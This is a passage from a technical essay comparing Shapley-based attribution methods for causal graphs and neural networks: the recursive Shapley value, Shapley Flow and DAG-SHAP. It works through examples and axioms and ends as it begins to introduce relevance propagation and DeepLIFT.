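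2. At any other node $j$, the players are the edges out of $j$. A coalition's payoff is the credit that $j$ would have received from its parents if only these outgoing edges had been active.
3. Each outgoing edge gets its Shapley value in the game at its node.

In symbols, the payoff of a set $A$ of edges out of $j$ is

$$v_j(A) = \sum_{i \text{ parent of } j} \phi_{ij}(A),$$

where $\phi_{ij}(A)$ is the credit of the edge from $i$ to $j$ when $j$'s other outgoing edges are inactive. To find it, we have to solve the parents' games again with those edges switched off. This in turn requires the grandparents' games, and so on up to $s$, where the payoff is simply the output.

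The slides for the 2021 paper illustrate this with a linear graph. $X_1$ and $X_2$ go from 0 to 1, $X_3 = 5X_1$, $X_4$ and $X_5$ equal $X_2$, and $Y = X_1 + X_3 + 2X_4 + 2X_5$, so the output rises by 10. In the game at $s$, $X_1$ gets 6 and $X_2$ gets 4. If $X_1$ could not pass its change to $X_3$, its credit would be 1, so the edge $X_1 \to X_3$ gets 5 and the direct edge $X_1 \to Y$ gets 1. The two edges out of $X_2$ get 2 each.

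### Two rocks and one bottle

A non-linear example shows more clearly what the recursion does. Singal and Michailidis discuss a standard causation puzzle in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Either rock would shatter it, but Suzy's gets there first. A simple model has only the two throws and the bottle, which shatters if either person throws. A more detailed model adds a node for each hit. Suzy hits if she throws, Billy hits if he throws and Suzy has not hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits.

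Suzy and Billy get $1/2$ each in both models. Singal and Michailidis present this as implementation invariance, and contrast it with Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's degree of responsibility. A person's degree of responsibility is $1/(\kappa + 1)$, where $\kappa$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that person. This measure also gives Suzy and Billy $1/2$ each in the simple model, but Billy's share can drop to zero in the detailed one. With $k$ people throwing, Suzy then gets $1/k$ and everyone else gets nothing, so the total responsibility for the broken bottle approaches zero as $k$ grows.

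Singal and Michailidis give only the credits of the two throwers, but we can work out the internal edges too. The node for Suzy's hit has one edge to the bottle and one to Billy's hit, which it prevents. Its game has these payoffs:

| Active edges out of Suzy's hit | Credit that the node would receive |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| only the edge to the bottle | 1/2 |
| only the edge to Billy's hit | −1/2 |
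| both | 1/2 |

The payoff is negative because, with only the second edge active, Suzy's rock can only stop Billy's. If Billy has already thrown, adding Suzy's throw saves the bottle and lowers the output from 1 to 0. If she throws first, the output stays at 0. The average change over the two orders is $-1/2$.

The Shapley values of this game are $3/4$ for the edge to the bottle and $-1/4$ for the edge to Billy's hit. Billy's throw adds $1/2$ to the node for his hit, so the node receives a total of $1/2 - 1/4 = 1/4$ and passes it to the bottle. The bottle's incoming edges carry $3/4$ and $1/4$, which sum to 1. Shapley Flow gives the same credits.

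Billy's rock doesn't hit the bottle in the background run, when nobody throws, or in the foreground run, when Suzy's rock gets there first. The edge from his hit to the bottle still gets a credit of $1/4$, because the calculation includes runs in which he throws and she doesn't. An analyst who looks only for components whose values differ between the background and foreground runs would miss Billy's hit.

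### The flow axioms

The uniqueness theorem has four axioms, which apply to the game at each node $j$.

- Flow conservation: the credits on the edges out of $s$ sum to the total change in output, and every intermediate node conserves flow.
- Flow symmetry: if two edges out of $j$ make the same marginal contributions to every coalition in the game $v_j$, they get equal credit.
- Flow nullity: if an edge out of $j$ never changes the payoff in $v_j$, it gets zero.
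- Flow linearity: for two games $v_j$ and $v'_j$ on the same edges, the credits in $v_j + v'_j$ are the sums of the credits in the separate games.

Singal and Michailidis prove that the recursive value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms, by applying Shapley's theorem at one node after another. At $s$, the axioms are Shapley's axioms for the edges to the sources. They determine the credits of those edges for every set of active edges further down, and these credits determine the games at the next nodes.

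We only need to argue that flow conservation at $j$ is the same as efficiency in the game $v_j$. When all the edges out of $j$ are active, $v_j$ is the credit that $j$ receives. When none is active, nothing that reaches $j$ can affect the output, so the edges into $j$ are dummies in their own games and $v_j(\emptyset) = 0$. Efficiency therefore requires the outgoing credits to sum to the incoming credit.

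Singal and Michailidis conclude that anyone who accepts the axioms should use only the recursive value. I think this treats the axioms as too much of an independent argument, because they refer to games that already come from the recursion. Someone who doubts that the credit a node would have received should be divided through a game among its outgoing edges has no reason to accept symmetry in that game.

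But Singal and Michailidis also give versions of symmetry and nullity that mention only the output. Two edges out of the same node get equal credit if activating one always gives the same output as activating the other, whichever other edges are active. An edge gets zero credit if activating it never changes the output. These versions are weaker because they apply in fewer cases, and they are much harder to reject.

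If the nodes have random noise, the theorem holds whether we divide the change in the expected output or in another summary of the output, such as its variance or a quantile.

### Direct and indirect effects

The two-route graph shows what the method adds to Pearl's older definitions. Write $f_2$ for the function that computes $X_2$ from $X_1$, and $f_Y$ for the function that computes $Y$ from both. The natural direct effect is

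$$f_Y(x_1, f_2(x'_1)) - f_Y(x'_1, f_2(x'_1)),$$

where $x_1$ is the foreground value of $X_1$ and $x'_1$ its background value. The natural indirect effect is

$$f_Y(x'_1, f_2(x_1)) - f_Y(x'_1, f_2(x'_1)).$$

We saw in the first section that both effects are zero in the AND version, because each is defined by activating one route while the other is inactive, which misses the interaction between the routes.

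Pearl later proposed a fix, the reverse indirect effect, which starts with the direct route already active. Adding the indirect route then changes the output from 0 to 1. Together with the direct effect of 0, this accounts for the whole change, but it gives all the credit to the indirect route. We could equally well start with the indirect route active and add the direct one, which would give the direct route all the credit. With three routes, there are already six orders to choose from.

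The recursive value averages over the two orders. In the game at $X_1$, each edge alone has a payoff of 0 and both together have a payoff of 1, so each gets $1/2$. The edge $X_2 \to Y$ gets $1/2$ by conservation. In the OR version, each edge alone has a payoff of 1, and each still gets $1/2$. In the chain of copies, every edge gets the full unit because each node has only one outgoing edge. All these credits match Shapley Flow's, so the recursive value also gives the same credits for AND and OR.

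Path-specific effects extend Pearl's definitions to graphs with more routes by activating one path at a time, and they have the same problem. Singal and Michailidis simulate a model in which race, age and sex affect income directly and through education, marital status and working hours. When race and sex change together at age 40, the probability of an income above a threshold rises by 0.43, but the path-specific effects sum to 0.54. The recursive credits sum to 0.43, including 0.20 for the direct edge from race and 0.19 for the direct edge from sex. Removing these two direct influences from the simulation reduces the credits of their edges to zero. This confirms that the method finds direct influences where the model contains them, but the results are not evidence about actual incomes, because Singal and Michailidis invented the equations.

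### Linear graphs

If every node is a weighted sum of its parents, we don't need the recursion. Let $a_{jk}$ be the weight of $X_j$ in the sum that gives $X_k$, and let $T_k$ be the effect on $Y$ of a unit change in $X_k$. To find $T_k$, multiply the weights along each path from $X_k$ to $Y$ and add up the products; for the output itself, $T_Y = 1$. The linear theorem of Singal and Michailidis then amounts to

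$$\phi_{jk} = (x_j - x'_j)\, a_{jk}\, T_k.$$

An edge's credit is the change that reaches its start node, multiplied by the edge's weight and by the effect of its end node on the output. In the linear example from the first section, the direct edge gets $1 \cdot 5 \cdot 1 = 5$, and the edges to $X_2$ and $X_3$ get 2 and 3, as before.

This is the method of path coefficients, which the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1918. Path-specific effects give the same answer here, and so does Shapley Flow, because the order of its messages makes no difference. The choice between the methods matters only for non-linear graphs.

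### The cost of exact and sampled values

For a linear graph, two passes through the nodes are enough, so the time grows in proportion to the number of nodes and edges. For a non-linear graph, the output may be different for every set of active edges. A dense graph with $n$ nodes has on the order of $n^2$ edges, so in the worst case the exact calculation takes on the order of $2^{n^2}$ steps.

To make sampling possible, Singal and Michailidis unroll the recursion into a sum over paths. Take an edge $(i, j)$ and a path $W$ from $s$ to $i$, and let $P$ be the edges of this path together with $(i, j)$. The other edges out of the nodes on $W$ are the path's sister edges. The credit of $(i, j)$ is

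$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_{W} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{V \subseteq P} (-1)^{|P| - |V|}\, y(V \cup A_W \cup R_W)\right],$$

where $A_W$ is a random set of sister edges and $R_W$ contains all the edges that start at nodes outside the path. The inner sum switches the edges in $P$ on and off in every combination, which for a path of three edges takes eight runs. The expectation uses the Shapley weights. To draw the sister edges at one node, we choose how many will be active, with every number equally likely, and then choose that many at random.

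Sampling the sister edges gives an unbiased estimate whose variance is proportional to $1/S$ for $S$ samples. Sampling removes the $2^{n^2}$ term but leaves the sum over paths and the inner sum, both of which can still grow exponentially. Singal and Michailidis note that one could sample these sums as well.

They tested the estimator on layered graphs in which every node multiplies all the nodes of the previous layer. With three layers of seven nodes (around 100 edges), estimating the credit of one edge took about 10 seconds for 100 samples and 90 seconds for 900. With five layers of seven nodes, 900 samples took around 7 hours. A transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads is far too large for this estimator unless the analyst also samples the paths.

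The right answers in this test were known in advance because the graph is regular. With $M$ nodes in each layer, conservation and symmetry require a credit of $1/M$ for each edge into the first layer or into the output, and $1/M^2$ for each edge in between. Shapley Flow gives the same numbers here, so the test checks the estimator and doesn't favour either method.

### A graph on which the two methods disagree

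For a disagreement, we need a node that changes value more than once during Shapley Flow's search and has more than one edge out. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ go from 0 to 1, with

$$X_3 = X_1 + X_2, \qquad X_4 = X_3, \qquad Y = X_4^2 \cdot X_3.$$

The output rises from 0 to $2^2 \cdot 2 = 8$. The entire increase passes through $X_3$, which feeds into $Y$ both directly and through $X_4$.

Shapley Flow's search visits $X_3$ twice, once for each source. On the first visit $X_3$ rises from 0 to 1, and on the second from 1 to 2. On each visit the search may take either outgoing edge first.

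| Visit | Credit if $X_3 \to X_4$ goes first | Credit if $X_3 \to Y$ goes first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | $X_3 \to X_4$: 0, $X_3 \to Y$: 1 | $X_3 \to X_4$: 1, $X_3 \to Y$: 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| second | $X_3 \to X_4$: 3, $X_3 \to Y$: 4 | $X_3 \to X_4$: 6, $X_3 \to Y$: 1 | 9/2 and 5/2 |

Before the second visit starts, $Y$ has received 1 along each route and the output is 1. If $X_4$ rises to 2 first, the output becomes $2^2 \cdot 1 = 4$, and the direct message then raises it to 8. If the direct message comes first, the output becomes $1^2 \cdot 2 = 2$, and the rise in $X_4$ then raises it to 8. Adding the credits from the two visits gives 5 for $X_3 \to X_4$ and 3 for $X_3 \to Y$.

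For the recursive value, $X_1$ and $X_2$ each have only one outgoing edge, so all the credit reaches $X_3$, and the payoff in $X_3$'s game is the change in output. If only $X_3 \to X_4$ is active, $Y$ receives 2 from $X_4$ but the background value 0 from $X_3$, and the output is 0. If only $X_3 \to Y$ is active, $X_4$ stays at 0 and the output is again 0. With both edges active the output is 8, so each edge gets 4.

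Both methods conserve flow here, since $5 + 3$ and $4 + 4$ are both 8. But Shapley Flow violates flow symmetry, even in the weaker version that mentions only the output. Activating either edge alone always leaves the output at 0, so the two edges should get equal credit.

This first example still allows a compromise, because Shapley Flow's 5 and 3 depend on weighting every search order equally. If the search took $X_3 \to X_4$ first three times out of four, the same procedure would give 4 and 4. No such reweighting works for a second output on the same graph. Let $Y$ be 1 only if $X_4 = 2$ and the value that $Y$ has received directly from $X_3$ is 0.

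The output is 0 in both the background and the foreground run, so there is no net change to divide. It also stays at 0 throughout every depth-first search, because the direct edge delivers a 1 on the first visit, before $X_4$ reaches 2. Both edges are therefore dummies in the sense of Wang and colleagues, and Shapley Flow gives each of them 0.

In the recursive game, activating only $X_3 \to X_4$ produces exactly the missing combination, with $X_4$ at 2 and a direct message of 0, so the payoff is 1. The other three coalitions have a payoff of 0. The credits are

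$$\phi_{34} = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(0 - 0) = \tfrac12, \qquad \phi_{3Y} = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(0 - 1) = -\tfrac12.$$

They sum to zero, as conservation requires.

### Stale messages and background messages

The two methods disagree because they treat a missing message differently. In Shapley Flow, as restated in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, each node stores the last value each parent sent it. On the second visit to $X_3$, the edge that has yet to transmit still holds the 1 from the first visit. In the recursive value, an inactive edge always holds the background value, however many sources have changed, so the states that matter for the edges out of $X_3$ have messages of 0 or 2, never 1.

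So each method averages over combinations that the other leaves out. With $X_4$ at 2, the search reaches a state in which the direct message is 1, and the recursive game at $X_3$ includes one in which it is 0. Neither state occurs when the network runs normally.

We can sharpen the conflict between the axioms by writing the second output as a difference, $Y = A - B$. Here $A$ is 1 if $X_4 = 2$, and $B$ is 1 if $X_4 = 2$ and the direct message is not 0.

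| Output | Shapley Flow: $X_3 \to X_4$, $X_3 \to Y$ | Recursive value: $X_3 \to X_4$, $X_3 \to Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| $B$ | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| $A - B$ | 0, 0 | 1/2, −1/2 |

The methods agree on $A$, which doesn't depend on the direct edge, and disagree only on $B$. In the search, the direct edge's first message arrives while $X_4$ is at most 1, so it can't change $B$ yet, and its second message makes no difference because the first was enough. The edge never changes the output at the moment it transmits, so it gets zero credit under the dummy axiom of Wang and colleagues. But blocking either edge keeps $B$ at 0, so both edges get equal credit under flow symmetry.

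No scheme can satisfy both lists of axioms on this graph. For the output $B$, each list requires the two edges' credits to sum to 1. The dummy axiom on Shapley Flow's list then requires credits of 1 and 0, while flow symmetry requires $1/2$ and $1/2$. The argument holds however we weight the orders of the search. It also needs only the weaker version of flow symmetry, so the conflict doesn't come from how the recursion defines its games.

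### When the choice matters

The recursive Shapley value and Shapley Flow agree whenever only one route leads from $s$ to each intermediate node. Each such node changes value once, from background to foreground, so the search never leaves a stale message, and the nested averages of the recursion match the random orders of the search. The methods also agree if every node that several routes reach has only one outgoing edge, because conservation then fixes the credit of that edge. This covers the two-route graph, the chain of copies, the model with the two rocks and the majority graph, where the recursive value again gives $0$, $1/2$ and $1/2$ to the three edges into the output. Copies that group edges can therefore change the recursive credits in the same way as they change Shapley Flow's.

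In a transformer, though, most heads have many routes into them and many edges out, so the methods will probably differ on a real model. Neither group of researchers has settled which to prefer. In their slides, Singal and colleagues contrast their "top-down" approach with a "bottom-up" one, but they do not mention Shapley Flow, which appeared in the same year. The 2024 paper leaves the comparison with machine-learning methods to the 2021 paper, and says that other sets of axioms might also be reasonable.

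I think the recursive value has the more useful payoff for someone who studies circuits, because replacing the message on one edge with its background value is an experiment she can run. In the graph above, this experiment shows that $B$ depends on the direct edge, which Shapley Flow's credit of zero would hide. The recursive credits still don't predict the size of the effect, since blocking the direct edge removes all of $B$ but the edge's credit is only $1/2$.

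Shapley Flow's credits here also depend on how she divides the input. If she treats $X_1$ and $X_2$ as a single source that changes all at once, the search visits $X_3$ only once, and the credits for $Y = X_4^2 \cdot X_3$ change from 5 and 3 to 4 and 4. The recursive credits are 4 and 4 either way. In a language model, Shapley Flow's credit for an edge deep inside the network can therefore depend on whether the prompt counts as one source or as many tokens, even when the same two runs are compared.

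## DAG-SHAP: credit that starts at intermediate nodes

Shapley Flow and the recursive value let credit enter the graph only at its sources, which is a limitation when an intermediate node adds something of its own. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* gives the example of three trains, where a delay to train A delays train B, which delays train C. If B also loses ten minutes through a fault of its own, we may want to credit B with those ten minutes and A with the rest.

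Sun and colleagues designed DAG-SHAP to separate the two. It assigns credit to edges, but a node's outgoing edges get credit only for what the node adds to the values it receives. The method applies to input features linked by a causal graph, where random noise at each node represents whatever its parents don't determine.

### Setting one edge at a time

When DAG-SHAP sets an edge, that edge carries its parent's foreground value, regardless of the parent's current value. Every other edge carries its parent's current value. Setting $X_1 \to X_2$ therefore changes what $X_2$ receives from $X_1$ but not what $X_1$'s other children receive from it.

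Let $U(S)$ be the expected output when the edges in $S$ are set. The credit of an edge $e$ is

$$\Psi(e) = \frac{1}{|\Pi|} \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} \left[ U(\text{edges up to and including } e) - U(\text{edges before } e) \right],$$

where $\Pi$ contains the orders in which all the edges into a node come before any edge out of it. A feature's credit is the sum over its outgoing edges.

Sun and colleagues use the two-route graph with noise, $X_2 = X_1 + N_2$, as their running example. They explain the input $(X_1, X_2) = (0.2, 0.8)$, so the foreground value of $N_2$ is 0.6. They leave the model unspecified, so let $Y = X_1 X_2$, and let $X_1$ and $N_2$ vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. On average, $X_1$ is 0.5 and $X_2$ is 1.

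| Edges set | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.583 |
| $X_1 \to X_2$ | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |
| $X_1 \to Y$ | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 |
| $X_1 \to X_2$ and $X_1 \to Y$ | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |
| $X_1 \to X_2$ and $X_2 \to Y$ | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| all three | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |

The edge $X_1 \to X_2$ must come before $X_2 \to Y$, which leaves three orders.

| Order | $X_1 \to X_2$ | $X_1 \to Y$ | $X_2 \to Y$ |
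|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 \to X_2$, $X_1 \to Y$, $X_2 \to Y$ | −0.233 | −0.210 | 0.020 |
| $X_1 \to X_2$, $X_2 \to Y$, $X_1 \to Y$ | −0.233 | −0.240 | 0.050 |
| $X_1 \to Y$, $X_1 \to X_2$, $X_2 \to Y$ | −0.060 | −0.383 | 0.020 |
| Average | −0.176 | −0.278 | 0.030 |

So $X_1$ gets $-0.453$ and $X_2$ gets $0.030$, which sum to the total change of $-0.423$. The credit of $X_2$ is positive even though its value, 0.8, is below average. $X_2$ is low only because $X_1$ is low, and its own part, 0.6, is slightly above average. Causal Shapley values with all orders give $X_2$ a credit of $-0.082$, because intervening to set $X_2$ to 0.8 also credits it with the part of its value that comes from $X_1$.

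### Four properties, defined in words

Sun and colleagues say that DAG-SHAP is the only method with all four of the following properties.

- Causality: a feature's credit depends on how the output changes under appropriate interventions, not on correlations.
- Efficiency: the credits of all the features sum to the difference between the output and its average.
- Externality: the credit takes account of coalitions that include all of the feature's descendants, so that it covers the gains from cooperating with them.
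- Exogeneity: the credit reflects only the feature's own influence, without what it inherits from other features.

They compare DAG-SHAP with seven earlier methods.

| Method | Causality | Efficiency | Externality | Exogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Shapley value | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley value with observed payoff | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Asymmetric Shapley value | yes | yes | no | yes |
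| Causal Shapley value, all orders | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Causal Shapley value, ancestors first | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Shapley Flow | yes | no | yes | no |
| Recursive Shapley value | yes | no | no | no |
| DAG-SHAP | yes | yes | yes | yes |

This comparison is the only support for the claim of uniqueness. An appendix argues that DAG-SHAP has the properties, but there is no proof that every other rule lacks one of them. If DAG-SHAP has them, so does a rule that, in the running example, gives the middle order a weight of $1/2$ and the other two $1/4$ each. The interventions are the same, the contributions still telescope in every order, and $X_1 \to Y$ still sometimes comes after $X_2 \to Y$, but the credit of $X_2$ rises from $0.030$ to $0.035$.

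Only efficiency has a precise definition. Causality depends on which interventions count as appropriate, and researchers disagree about this. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum defended the flat payoff on causal grounds, yet the table marks the flat value as lacking causality.

The table's entries for exogeneity are hard to reconcile with the definition. The table lists causal Shapley values with all orders as having this property, while the text criticises them for mixing a feature's own contribution with what it inherits. The table also lists the observed payoff as having it, although that payoff gives credit for correlations.

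DAG-SHAP doesn't always have externality. In a plain chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to Y$, the edge out of $X_1$ must come before the edge out of $X_2$, so $X_1$ never joins a coalition that includes its descendant. The proof in the appendix assumes that a feature has a route to the output that avoids the descendant. Without such a route, DAG-SHAP lacks externality for the same reason as the asymmetric values, and on this chain the two methods give identical credits.

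One of the paper's worked examples also contains a mistake. The model is $Y = \max(X_1, X_2)$ with $X_2 = X_1 + N_2$, and the input is $(1, 2)$. Sun and colleagues report credits of $3/2$ for $X_1$ and $1/2$ for $X_2$, and argue that $X_1$ should get more because it also acts through $X_2$. But their calculation starts from an output of 0, then lets the noise vary uniformly between 0 and 1. If $X_1$ and the noise both vary uniformly throughout, each feature gets $1/2$. If both are 0 in the background throughout, each feature gets 1. Their criticism of node interventions still holds, because causal Shapley values give $X_2$ three times as much as $X_1$ in both cases.

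### The conflict with flow conservation

If inflow equals outflow at $X_2$, then $X_2$ adds nothing of its own. In DAG-SHAP, the inflow to $X_2$ is $-0.176$ and the outflow is $0.030$. The two need not match, because the outgoing edge measures only what $X_2$ itself adds.

Conservation also rules out efficiency over all features in the chain of copies, as we saw with Shapley Flow. In the two-route graph without noise nodes, credit that passes through $X_2$ is counted on two edges, so a rule could satisfy both axioms only by giving all the credit to the direct edge, however much the output depends on $X_2$.

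A defender of Shapley Flow can reply that the graph is missing a source. Wang and colleagues attached an independent noise node to each feature in their experiments. A noise node has no parents, so it can introduce credit. The total credit entering $X_2$ from $X_1$ and the noise node then equals the credit leaving it. Adding noise nodes to the running example, with the same average background, gives the following credits.

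| Edge | DAG-SHAP | Shapley Flow with noise nodes |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1 \to Y$ | −0.278 | −0.312 |
| $X_1 \to X_2$ | −0.176 | −0.147 |
| $N_2 \to X_2$ | not in the graph | 0.035 |
| $X_2 \to Y$ | 0.030 | −0.112 |

If we take a feature's credit from its noise node, $X_2$ gets $0.035$ and $X_1$, which is a source, gets $-0.458$. These are close to DAG-SHAP's credits, and they also sum to $-0.423$, because the edges out of the sources form a cut. The sources can go in any order, so a feature's noise sometimes comes after its descendants' noise, even in a plain chain. Shapley Flow with noise nodes therefore has all four properties as Sun and colleagues word them. The two failures listed for it in the table apply only to the graph without noise nodes.

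### When the noise is unknown

The reply requires the analyst to know what the noise was. For a continuous feature, Wang and colleagues fit a function that predicts the feature from its parents and take the prediction error as the noise. This assumes that the noise is added to the function's output.

For a discrete feature, the observed value narrows the noise down only to a range. Suppose the fitted function gives a binary feature a 30% chance of being 0. DAG-SHAP then treats the noise as uniform between 0 and 1, and the feature is 0 when the noise is below 0.3. If the observed value is 0, DAG-SHAP repeatedly draws the noise from between 0 and 0.3 and averages the resulting credits.

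Even knowing the graph and the data's distribution exactly may not determine the credits. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair coins in the data, and the graph has an edge $X_1 \to X_2$. The equations $X_2 = N_2$ and $X_2 = X_1 \oplus N_2$ fit equally well, where $\oplus$ is XOR and the noise $N_2$ is a fair coin. Let the output be $X_2$, and let both features go from 0 to 1. Under the first equation, $N_2$ changes from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. Under the second, $N_2$ stays at 0, so $X_1$ gets all the credit.

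DAG-SHAP avoids this problem because it needs only the distribution of each feature given its parents. Here, setting $X_1$ leaves the expected output at $1/2$, and setting $X_2 \to Y$ raises it to 1. So $X_1$ gets 0 and $X_2$ gets $1/2$ under either equation. This helps when an analyst has only data and a causal graph, but it also means the analyst can't tell from the credits which mechanism produced the data.

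### Intrinsic causal contributions

Dominik Janzing and others had already used noise to isolate what each node adds, in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*. They substitute the equations into each other until the target is a function of the noise terms alone, $X_n = F(N_1, \dots, N_n)$, and treat the noise terms as players. A coalition's payoff is how much knowing its members' noise reduces uncertainty about $X_n$, measured by variance or entropy. Each node gets the Shapley value of its noise term.

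If we take $X_2$ in the running example as the target, its variance is $1/6$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ contribute $1/12$ each. These intrinsic contributions describe the whole population, while DAG-SHAP explains one input. On the boundary between the noise nodes and everything else, Shapley Flow is the ordinary Shapley value of the noise terms, and it gives the intrinsic contributions if we replace the output's value with its uncertainty.

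The paper explains the method's purpose with an example in which three authors write a document in turn. Each author's intrinsic contribution is the one section they add. But the last author could have changed all three sections, so an ordinary intervention attributes the most influence to that author. To measure intrinsic contributions, Janzing and others use structure-preserving interventions, which keep a node's usual dependence on its parents and randomise only the noise.

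A copying node adds no noise, so it gets zero credit and leaves every other node's credit unchanged. Intrinsic contributions therefore have insertion invariance. But they can change if the analyst omits an ancestor. For example, if $X_2$ copies $X_1$ and $X_1$ is left out of the graph, $X_2$ gets all of $X_1$'s credit.

The contributions also depend on the equations. In the two-coin example, $X_1$ contributes nothing to the entropy of $X_2$ if $X_2 = N_2$, but half a bit under the XOR equation. Janzing and others defend this with the example of a text encrypted with a secret key. Without the key, the encrypted version looks independent of the text, but the text still contributed to it. Sun and colleagues set the method aside because the noise usually can't be identified, and because the method divides uncertainty instead of explaining a single prediction.

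### Experiments against a split graph

Sun and colleagues tested DAG-SHAP on one synthetic and two real datasets. In the synthetic dataset, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are uniform between 0 and 10, $X_3$ and $X_4$ each equal $X_1 + X_2$ plus their own uniform noise, and $Y = X_1 X_3 + X_2 X_4$. The census data has six features, including age and occupation, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than \$50,000. In the Griliches data, the model predicts the logarithm of weekly income from IQ, education and years in the current job.

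The table gives each method's mean absolute error against a benchmark, for a neural network (NN) and for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

| Method | Synthetic: NN | Synthetic: XGBoost | Census: NN | Census: XGBoost | Griliches: NN | Griliches: XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 4.21 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Flat Shapley value | 19.80 | 21.30 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
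| Observed payoff | 31.02 | 32.15 | 0.61 | 1.59 | 2.44 | 0.67 |
| Causal, all orders | 58.75 | 33.98 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 94.09 | 0.63 | 2.11 | 1.76 | 0.95 |

DAG-SHAP has the smallest error everywhere, but the benchmark strongly favours it. Sun and colleagues built the benchmark by splitting each feature that has several outgoing edges into copies with one outgoing edge each, calculating asymmetric causal Shapley values on the split graph, and adding up the copies' credits. When every node has only one outgoing edge, ordering the nodes is the same as ordering the edges, so the benchmark is essentially DAG-SHAP itself. The results therefore show that the sampling procedure approximately reproduces the intended credits, but give no independent reason to prefer those credits.

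Sun and colleagues left Shapley Flow and the recursive value out of their comparison, arguing that every feature in these datasets has its own contribution. Adding noise nodes would have made it possible to include them, most easily in the synthetic data, where the noise is known exactly.

They also timed the method on a graph with 100 features and 200 edges. With 128 sampled orders and 128 parallel threads, explaining one input took 57.5 seconds, and two independent runs differed by about 5%. The paper's algorithm draws random orders and discards those that violate the graph's constraints. Only about one order in $10^{24}$ would survive on this graph, so a practical implementation has to construct valid orders directly.

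### Networks without noise

A trained network usually has no noise at its internal nodes. Every edge that starts at a noiseless node gets zero credit, for the same reason that asymmetric values give zero credit to a node that arrives after all its ancestors.

| Graph | $X_1 \to Y$ | $X_1 \to X_2$ | All later edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes, AND | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Two routes, OR | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
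| Chain of copies | not in the graph | 1 | 0 |

The difference between AND and OR comes from the order constraint. Because $X_2 \to Y$ has to follow $X_1 \to X_2$, the edge $X_1 \to X_2$ comes before the direct edge in two of the three allowed orders. One more copying node on the indirect route would change $2/3$ and $1/3$ to $3/4$ and $1/4$. Copies can also shift credit between independent sources, as they do with asymmetric values.

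In a transformer, DAG-SHAP would give all the credit to the edges out of the input. This is correct if we want to know what the attention heads add that the input didn't determine. It is useless to a circuit analyst, because cutting $X_2 \to Y$ in the AND version destroys the whole effect even though that edge gets no credit. DAG-SHAP could credit internal nodes only if the analyst's graph described the network imperfectly, as attribution graphs do. Their error nodes stand for the computation that a simplified model of the network misses.

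## Passing credit back layer by layer: DeepLIFT, relevance propagation and DeepSHAP

Shapley Flow, the recursive value and DAG-SHAP all need many runs of the network, and for a transformer the number quickly becomes impractical. A much faster family of methods starts with the credit at the output and works backwards. A local rule splits each node's credit among its parents, and each parent adds up the shares it receives from its children. This takes about as long as one backward pass, the step that computes gradients during training.

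Such methods conserve flow by construction. Let $\Delta_k$ be the change in node $k$ from its background to its foreground value, and let $c_{jk}$ be the part of that change that the rule assigns to parent $j$, so that the parts sum to $\Delta_k$. If node $k$ has credit $R_k$, then

$$\phi_{jk} = R_k\,\frac{c_{jk}}{\Delta_k}, \qquad R_j = \sum_{k \text{ child of } j} \phi_{jk}.$$

The edges into $k$ carry $R_k$ in total, and so do the edges out of it. The output starts with credit for its whole change, $f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}')$, so the credits across every cut sum to that change. In the chain of copies, every edge gets the full unit, as under Shapley Flow.

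### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and others introduced in 2015, came first. It starts with the output itself instead of a change in the output, so it has no explicit background. In the form given in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, a unit $i$ with value $a_i$ receives

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, r_j,$$

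where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer and $r_j$ is the relevance of $j$.

Suppose a unit with relevance $1$ has two parents with values $2$ and $1$ and weights $1$ and $-1$. This rule gives them $2$ and $-1$. A common variant, the gamma rule, multiplies the positive weights by $1 + \gamma$ before splitting, so with $\gamma = 1$ the parents get $4/3$ and $-1/3$. Both rules conserve relevance. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) trace credit through transformers with their own backward rule. They object that when different rules give different scores, one can't say what a score means or which rule is better.

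*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that relevance propagation reduces to multiplying each input by the gradient of the output if the activation functions are piecewise linear. This takes little compute, but a gradient only describes how the output changes very close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of $f(x) = 1 - \max(1 - x, 0)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so the only input gets no credit.

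DeepLIFT replaces the gradient with a ratio of finite changes. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) defines it as follows.

1. Run the network on the background and foreground inputs and record the change in every node.
2. At a weighted sum, assign each parent its weight times its own change.
3. At a nonlinear function with a single input, assign the whole change to that input. This is the rescale rule.
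4. Divide each contribution by the parent's change to get a multiplier, $m_{jk} = c_{jk}/\Delta_j$. To get from a node to the output, multiply the multipliers along each path and add up the products.

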